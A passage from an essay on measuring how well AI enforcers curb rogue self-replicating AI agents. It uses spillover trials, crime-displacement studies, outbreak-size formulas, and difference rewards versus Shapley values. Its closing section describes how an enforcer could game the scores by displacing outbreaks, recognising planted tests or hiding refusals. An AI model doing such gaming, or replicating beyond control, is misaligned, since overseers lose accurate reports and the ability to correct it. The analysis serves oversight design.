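|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| Outbreaks move | 3 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| Deterrence spreads | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |

An overseer who relied on the apparent gain would choose an enforcer that mostly moved the problem elsewhere over one that eliminated more than two-thirds of it.

Running the trial for longer won't solve this, because the overseer never observes how many outbreaks each group would have had without the enforcer. Suppose the group with the enforcer has three outbreaks and the other group has 12. If each would otherwise have had 12, no outbreaks moved between the groups and the enforcer prevented nine. If each would have had 7.5 on average, it prevented none overall, and if each would have had six, it caused three more.

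Watson, Hancock and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in *Embracing Spillover*, for trials that treat a fixed number of places, any of which might affect any other. The data can show how spillover changes with distance, but not its overall level, however large the trial. Researchers often try to avoid the problem with a "fried egg" design, which leaves a buffer zone around each treated area. Watson, Hancock and colleagues object that spacing areas apart doesn't guarantee an absence of spillover, and makes it impossible to check. Buffer zones would be of little use on the internet, since an agent can move to a server in another country as easily as to one in the same building. A protected company's nearest neighbours, in this sense, might be the companies that accept the same payment cards.

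The overseer could find the missing number by randomly assigning the enforcer to none, half or all of the companies in each region, then comparing the regional totals. If these were 16, 15 and 4, the enforcer would seem to prevent little replication until rogue agents had nowhere else to go. This works only if few agents cross between regions. *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (2026) gives the example of a South African trial meant to increase HIV testing, in which families often spanned several communities, so a programme in one could affect people in another. Nobody knows where the boundaries between regions would lie for rogue agents.

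The overseer also has no past records of rogue replication at each company from which to forecast how much would have happened without enforcement. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) sets out forecasting methods of this kind for cases where no untouched comparison group exists, and applies its framework to the car thefts in Buenos Aires.

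### Bogotá and Fortaleza

The policing experiment in Bogotá shows how much spillover can matter. Blattman and colleagues estimated that over eight months, the extra patrols and services prevented about 100 reported crimes on the streets that received them. But their best estimate for the whole city was an increase of about 800 crimes, or 2%, because very small increases on tens of thousands of nearby streets added up. They estimated that property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. They also surveyed about 24,000 residents and found no sign that the extra patrols had changed how readily people reported crimes.

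The citywide increase may not be real, since its 90% range includes zero. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) reanalysed the data and also urges caution about treating them as evidence of displacement. But an evaluation of only the patrolled streets would have reported a small success and missed the possibility that the programme did nothing or made matters worse.

Police roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil, had a more encouraging result. In *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, Carvalho and Guerra (2025) studied 3,423 of them from 2012 and 2013. Officers blocked a street for five or six hours and stopped about 100 vehicles, at times and places that drivers couldn't predict. Violent crime in the area fell by about 35% during a roadblock. It rose by 6% just after the police left, but then fell enough over the next two or three days to offset the rise, and no crime seemed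 to move to other streets within 1.5 kilometres.

Carvalho and Guerra suggest that the roadblocks' unpredictability may have kept crime from moving. If so, an AI enforcer might do better to change its coverage at random than to keep guarding the same companies. But they studied only violent crime, which didn't seem to move in Bogotá either, so their result conflicts less with the Bogotá result than it first appears to. We may therefore learn little from the roadblocks about people who release agents for profit, who are probably more like thieves.

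A review of 102 similar programmes, which Blattman and colleagues cite, found signs that benefits spread to nearby areas in about a quarter of them and signs of harm to nearby areas in another quarter. An overseer therefore can't assume that spillover will be helpful or that it will be harmful. Most such studies also cover only the immediate surroundings, and a rogue agent could move much further.

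### Is it fair to leave some companies unprotected?

Medical ethicists generally accept a trial only if there is equipoise, meaning uncertainty about whether the treatment does more good than harm. A trial of AI enforcers would meet this condition at first, since an enforcer might do more harm than good by shutting down legitimate agents. The uncertainty would shrink as evidence accumulated, so the overseer should decide in advance how much evidence would end the trial early.

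Researchers often defend a stepped introduction by saying that everybody eventually receives the treatment. Of 31 trial reports and plans published between 2010 and 2014, 13 made this argument. Prost and colleagues reject it because, if withholding something effective is wrong, it is hard to see why delaying it would be acceptable. They think a better defence is the practical one that when an organisation can't start everywhere at once, somebody has to go last, and drawing lots is a fair way to choose who. This defence is weaker for software, which a developer might install at 40 companies within a week, though connecting it to each company's systems and handling complaints could take much longer.

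Most drug trials put only their own participants at risk, but a rogue agent on an unprotected server could send spam or break into computers anywhere, harming people who never agreed to take part. If a single outbreak could plausibly grow without limit, leaving companies unprotected for the sake of a measurement would be very hard to justify.

The overseer could then compare one enforcer with another, so that every company has some protection. Chen and colleagues analyze stepped trials like this, with more than one treatment. If companies using enforcer A have four outbreaks each and those using B have six, A appears to prevent two more outbreaks per company than B, whether each company would have had seven or 70 without an enforcer. The overseer can use this difference to choose between A and B, but not to decide whether enforcers are worth paying for.

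Displacement can also distort this comparison. If an enforcer drives rogue agents to companies assigned to its rival, its own figure falls and its rival's rises, and both changes make it look more effective. Assigning whole regions to each enforcer would reduce the problem, again provided that agents seldom move between regions.

### Outbreaks that stay small

An enforcer can also help by keeping outbreaks small, which a count of outbreaks would miss. Let *r* be the average number of copies that each rogue agent makes before it stops running. On average, the first agent makes *r* copies, those copies make *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, one introduction leads to an average of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) agents in all. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the same formula for diseases that spread between people too weakly to sustain themselves.

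If an enforcer cuts *r* from 0.9 to 0.5, the average outbreak shrinks from 10 agents to 2. With 20 introductions a year, this prevents 160 rogue agents a year, although there are still 20 outbreaks. If the enforcer eventually removes every rogue agent, it removes 40 a year instead of 200.

Reducing *r* matters most when it is close to 1. Cutting it from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the average outbreak, from 20 agents to 10, whereas cutting it from 0.5 to 0.45 only reduces the average from 2 to about 1.8.

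When *r* is above 1, the sum has no limit. Some outbreaks still die out by chance, because the first agent may stop before it makes any copies. In the standard model, a share 1/*r* of introductions die out, so if *r* is 2, half of them fail, and the chance that three separate introductions all fail is one in eight. The outbreaks that survive grow until they run out of machines or money.

The number of agents prevented then depends on when the overseer stops counting. Cutting *r* from 2 to 1.5 prevents an average of about 1,900 agents over the first ten generations of copying and about 2.1 million over the first 20. A company selling an enforcer could report almost any figure by choosing the date. The time the enforcer gained is a more informative measure. With *r* at 1.5, the average number of new copies per generation takes about 17 generations to reach 1,000, instead of ten. That delay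 could give defenders time to bring *r* below 1.

The overseer can't work out *r* from the total number of rogue agents. A hundred agents could come from ten introductions with an *r* of 0.9, or from 50 with an *r* of 0.5, and the first case is much closer to runaway growth. The sizes of separate outbreaks are more useful, because *r* is roughly 1 minus the ratio of outbreaks to agents. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, tested this approach on monkeypox cases recorded in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984. They estimated *r* at 0.30 from outbreak sizes alone, with a 95% range of 0.21 to 0.42, and got the same estimate and range from detailed records of who had infected whom.

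Estimates for rogue agents would probably be worse. Investigators notice a large outbreak more easily than a single agent, and missing the small outbreaks would make *r* look too high. The estimate is also less certain if a few agents make most of the copies. In Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's simulations, the rate of false alarms about a change in *r* rose from 5% to as much as 15% when the assumed amount of unevenness was wrong. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that when simulated AI agents passed on harmful content, a few of them did most of the spreading.

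*r* might also rise as the number of agents grows. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models rogue agents that work together, so a larger group is more likely to gain access to more computers. In one example, a group of 16 agents would shrink, while a group of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow. The model doesn't show that real agents are near such a threshold. But if one exists, measuring *r* in small outbreaks would be falsely reassuring, and an enforcer that kept every outbreak small would have prevented far more than the formula suggests.

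### Credit for what only one enforcer would have stopped

After estimating how many outbreaks were prevented in total, the overseer may have to divide the credit between enforcers. Suppose a network would have had 100 outbreaks without enforcers, and enforcers A and B each stop 90% of those that reach them. Either one alone would prevent 90. Together they prevent 99, because the second stops nine of the ten that get past the first.

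A member's difference reward is the group's result with everyone present minus its result with that member absent. The network avoids 99 outbreaks with both enforcers and would avoid 90 without A, so A's difference reward is nine, and so is B's. The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea for systems in which many programs learn at once. They called one version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like had he never been born. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) explains it loosely as how much the system's result would change if the agent had never existed.

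Difference rewards give enforcers good incentives. The amount the overseer subtracts doesn't depend on anything A does, so A can raise its score only by improving the overall result. If A let a rogue agent multiply to remove more copies later, the overall result would get worse and A's score would fall. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer add that subtracting this amount removes much of the noise from other agents' activity, so a learning agent can more easily tell what its own actions achieved.

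This works only if the overseer measures the result everywhere. In the displacement example, an enforcer would get credit for preventing five outbreaks if it were scored only on its own companies, but for preventing one if it were scored on both groups.

### Shapley values

The two enforcers prevented 99 outbreaks, but their difference rewards add up to only 18. Either enforcer alone would have stopped the other 81, so neither gets credit for them.

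In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the whole amount. His method adds the enforcers one at a time, credits each with the improvement it makes, and averages that credit over every possible order. A adds 90 if it comes first and nine if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 49.5. B's is the same, and the two values add up to the full 99.

For *n* enforcers, let v(C) be the number of outbreaks that a group C would prevent by itself. The Shapley value of enforcer *i*, as Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give it, is

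φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

where |C| is the number of enforcers in C and the sum runs over every group C that doesn't contain *i*. The first bracket is the share of possible orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before *i*.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) gives the main reasons for considering this fair. Members who contribute equally get equal credit, a member who contributes nothing gets none, and the credits sum to the total. This is the only rule that meets these conditions and also makes credit for separate tasks add up.

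### Whom to keep and how to pay them

An overseer deciding whether to keep an enforcer should use its difference reward. If each enforcer costs as much as the harm from 20 outbreaks, dropping A would allow nine outbreaks and save the equivalent of 20. An overseer who relied on A's Shapley value of 49.5 would wrongly keep it. The overseer must decide about one enforcer at a time, because dropping both would allow all 99 outbreaks. Each has a difference reward of nine while both are running, but B's rises to 90 once A is dropped.

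Shapley values are better for sharing a budget. An overseer with $990,000 to spend, at $10,000 per prevented outbreak, could pay each enforcer's developer $495,000 and have nothing left over. Difference rewards at the same rate would distribute only $180,000. They can also exceed the budget. Suppose one enforcer can only find rogue agents, another can only shut them down, and together they prevent 90 outbreaks. Removing either would lose all 90, so their difference rewards add up to 180, while their Shapley values are 45 each and add up to 90.

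However, a developer could inflate its Shapley value by copying its own software. Suppose the company behind B enters an identical enforcer under another name. A's Shapley value falls to 36, and the two copies of B get 31.5 each. The company's total rises from 49.5 to 63, although the second copy prevents no additional replication. Under difference rewards, each copy would get zero, because the other would stop the same replication without it. An overseer that paid by Shapley value would have to find out which enforcers were near-copies and treat them as one.

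Researchers who train teams of language-model agents face a similar choice between Shapley values and difference rewards. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared the two and recommends Shapley values when fairness matters most and the budget allows, and difference rewards as the default when precision and efficiency matter. Research on other kinds of selection supports the warning about duplicates. According to *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), choosing the training data with the highest Shapley values can pick out duplicates and do no better than choosing at random. *MinShap* (2026) shows that an input can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once a model has all the others.

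Exact Shapley values also require a result for every possible group, and ten enforcers can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes this calculation as often prohibitive and discourages free-riding with comparisons that need less computation. The training method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) has "Shapley" in its name, but in practice it uses a difference reward, which measures how the result changes when one worker agent is absent. The method improved average scores by about 14% over other multi-agent methods.

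Jiang and colleagues avoid rerunning the team by taking a single run and tracing which agents' messages the final answer depended on. In a test with three agents answering medical questions, their method needed 85.7% fewer calls to the language model than the full calculation and ranked the agents' contributions in much the same order.

These shortcuts would help little with quiet prevention. Nobody can rerun last year without one of the enforcers, the way a laboratory can rerun a team of agents without one of its members, and deterrence leaves no messages to trace. To calculate either kind of credit for A and B, the overseer would need to estimate outbreaks in areas with only A, only B and both. Shapley values also require areas with neither. That might be feasible for two enforcers, but there may not be enough hosting companies in the world to do it for ten.

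### A scorecard for a busy and a quiet enforcer

An overseer could combine these measures in a scorecard. Suppose there are 30 regions, each a group of hosting companies, and rogue agents rarely move between regions. The overseer randomly assigns ten regions to a busy enforcer and ten to a quiet one, while the last ten wait a year for an enforcer. Investigators not paid by either developer then use hosting bills and victims' complaints to count the outbreaks and trace the copies. The figures are invented.

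| Average per region over the year | No enforcer | Busy enforcer | Quiet enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Rogue agents per outbreak | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Outbreaks prevented (95% range) | – | 6 (2 to 10) | 14 (11 to 17) |
| Planted agents found (out of 20 in all) | – | 17 | 18 |
| Wrongful removals | – | 40 | 3 |
| Legitimate customers refused | – | 10 | 100 |
| Fee | – | $200,000 | $300,000 |
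| Removals (diagnostic only) | – | 180 | 15 |

The busy enforcer removed 12 times as many agents as the quiet one, but 40 of its 180 removals were wrongful, and the other 140 were of rogue agents that had already started running. Each of the quiet enforcer's regions had only 12 rogue agents.

The quiet enforcer prevents outbreaks partly by turning customers away, including some legitimate ones, and a list of removals would not show the lost business. If each refused customer costs $500 in lost business and each wrongful removal costs $1,000, the busy enforcer costs $245,000 per region and the quiet one $353,000. The overseer would pay $108,000 more for eight fewer outbreaks, or $13,500 for each outbreak prevented. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm an outbreak does, and the figure does not include the added benefit of smaller outbreaks.

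The difference of eight outbreaks has a 95% range of about 5 to 11 if outbreaks occur independently. That range would be too narrow if one attacker caused many of them. With only one region for each enforcer, the same difference would have a range of about −1 to 17, and the overseer couldn't be confident that the quiet enforcer was any better. The planted tests suggest that both enforcers can detect replication, but they can't show which is better, since the difference between 17 and 18 could easily be chance.

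Enforcers earn no points for removals, but the number of removals can help the overseer notice a problem. If the busy enforcer's removals tripled one month while the investigators found no more outbreaks than usual, a software fault might be causing it to shut down legitimate agents.

*Assessing the Aftermath* used outcomes to judge police action against websites that sell attacks on other sites. Police seized 62 domains in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of the sites seized in the second wave came back, typically within two days. According to attack records from several sources, the first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, the second had little effect, and attacks returned to their usual level within about six weeks.

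In an earlier British campaign, from December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for these services that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds and took down no websites. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while those on other countries kept rising. We can't be certain that the advertisements were the cause, but if we judged enforcers only by how many websites they removed, the campaign would get no credit even if the evidence were conclusive.

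### How each item could be gamed

An enforcer could lower its outbreak count by driving rogue agents into other regions, so the overseer has to track the total number of outbreaks as well as the number in each region. A dishonest developer might arrange outbreaks in its rival's regions, or in regions without an enforcer, to make its own results look better by comparison. Keeping the region assignments secret would make this harder, but an attacker could probably find out which enforcer a company uses by testing it.

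The number of agents per outbreak depends on how copies are grouped into outbreaks. Recording one outbreak of ten agents as five outbreaks of two would make the enforcer look good at keeping outbreaks small. But it would also raise the outbreak count, so the overseer should read the two figures together and check them against the total number of rogue agents.

Planted tests lose their value if the enforcer learns to recognise them. A good score on them should therefore never make up for bad results in the regions themselves.

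An enforcer can avoid wrongful removals most easily by removing nothing. It might also keep the recorded number low by suspending agents indefinitely instead of removing them, or its developer might make complaints so tedious that few owners file them. Reviewers should examine a random sample of everything the enforcer stopped, whether or not anyone complained.

Refusals are even easier to hide. A company can ask for so many documents that customers give up, then report that it refused nobody. The overseer could send ordinary customers to open accounts and see how many succeed.

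A developer can keep its fee low by leaving work to others. If the hosting company's staff have to investigate every warning, the cost should include their time. The first year's fee may also be discounted to attract customers who would find it hard to switch later.

The developer of a weak enforcer can benefit from uncertain results. It might ask for a trial in only a few regions, then point out that the results show no clear difference between its enforcer and a rival. A developer with several years of data could choose the months in which its enforcer looks best. The overseer should fix the number of regions, the dates and the method of analysis before the trial begins.

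An enforcer has the least reason to inflate its removal figures, as long as they really don't affect its score. If the overseer starts renewing contracts with the enforcers that look busiest, developers will notice, and the multitask problem will return as effort shifts towards removals. To avoid this, the overseer could give the removal figures only to the engineers who look for faults, and not to the staff who decide on renewals.
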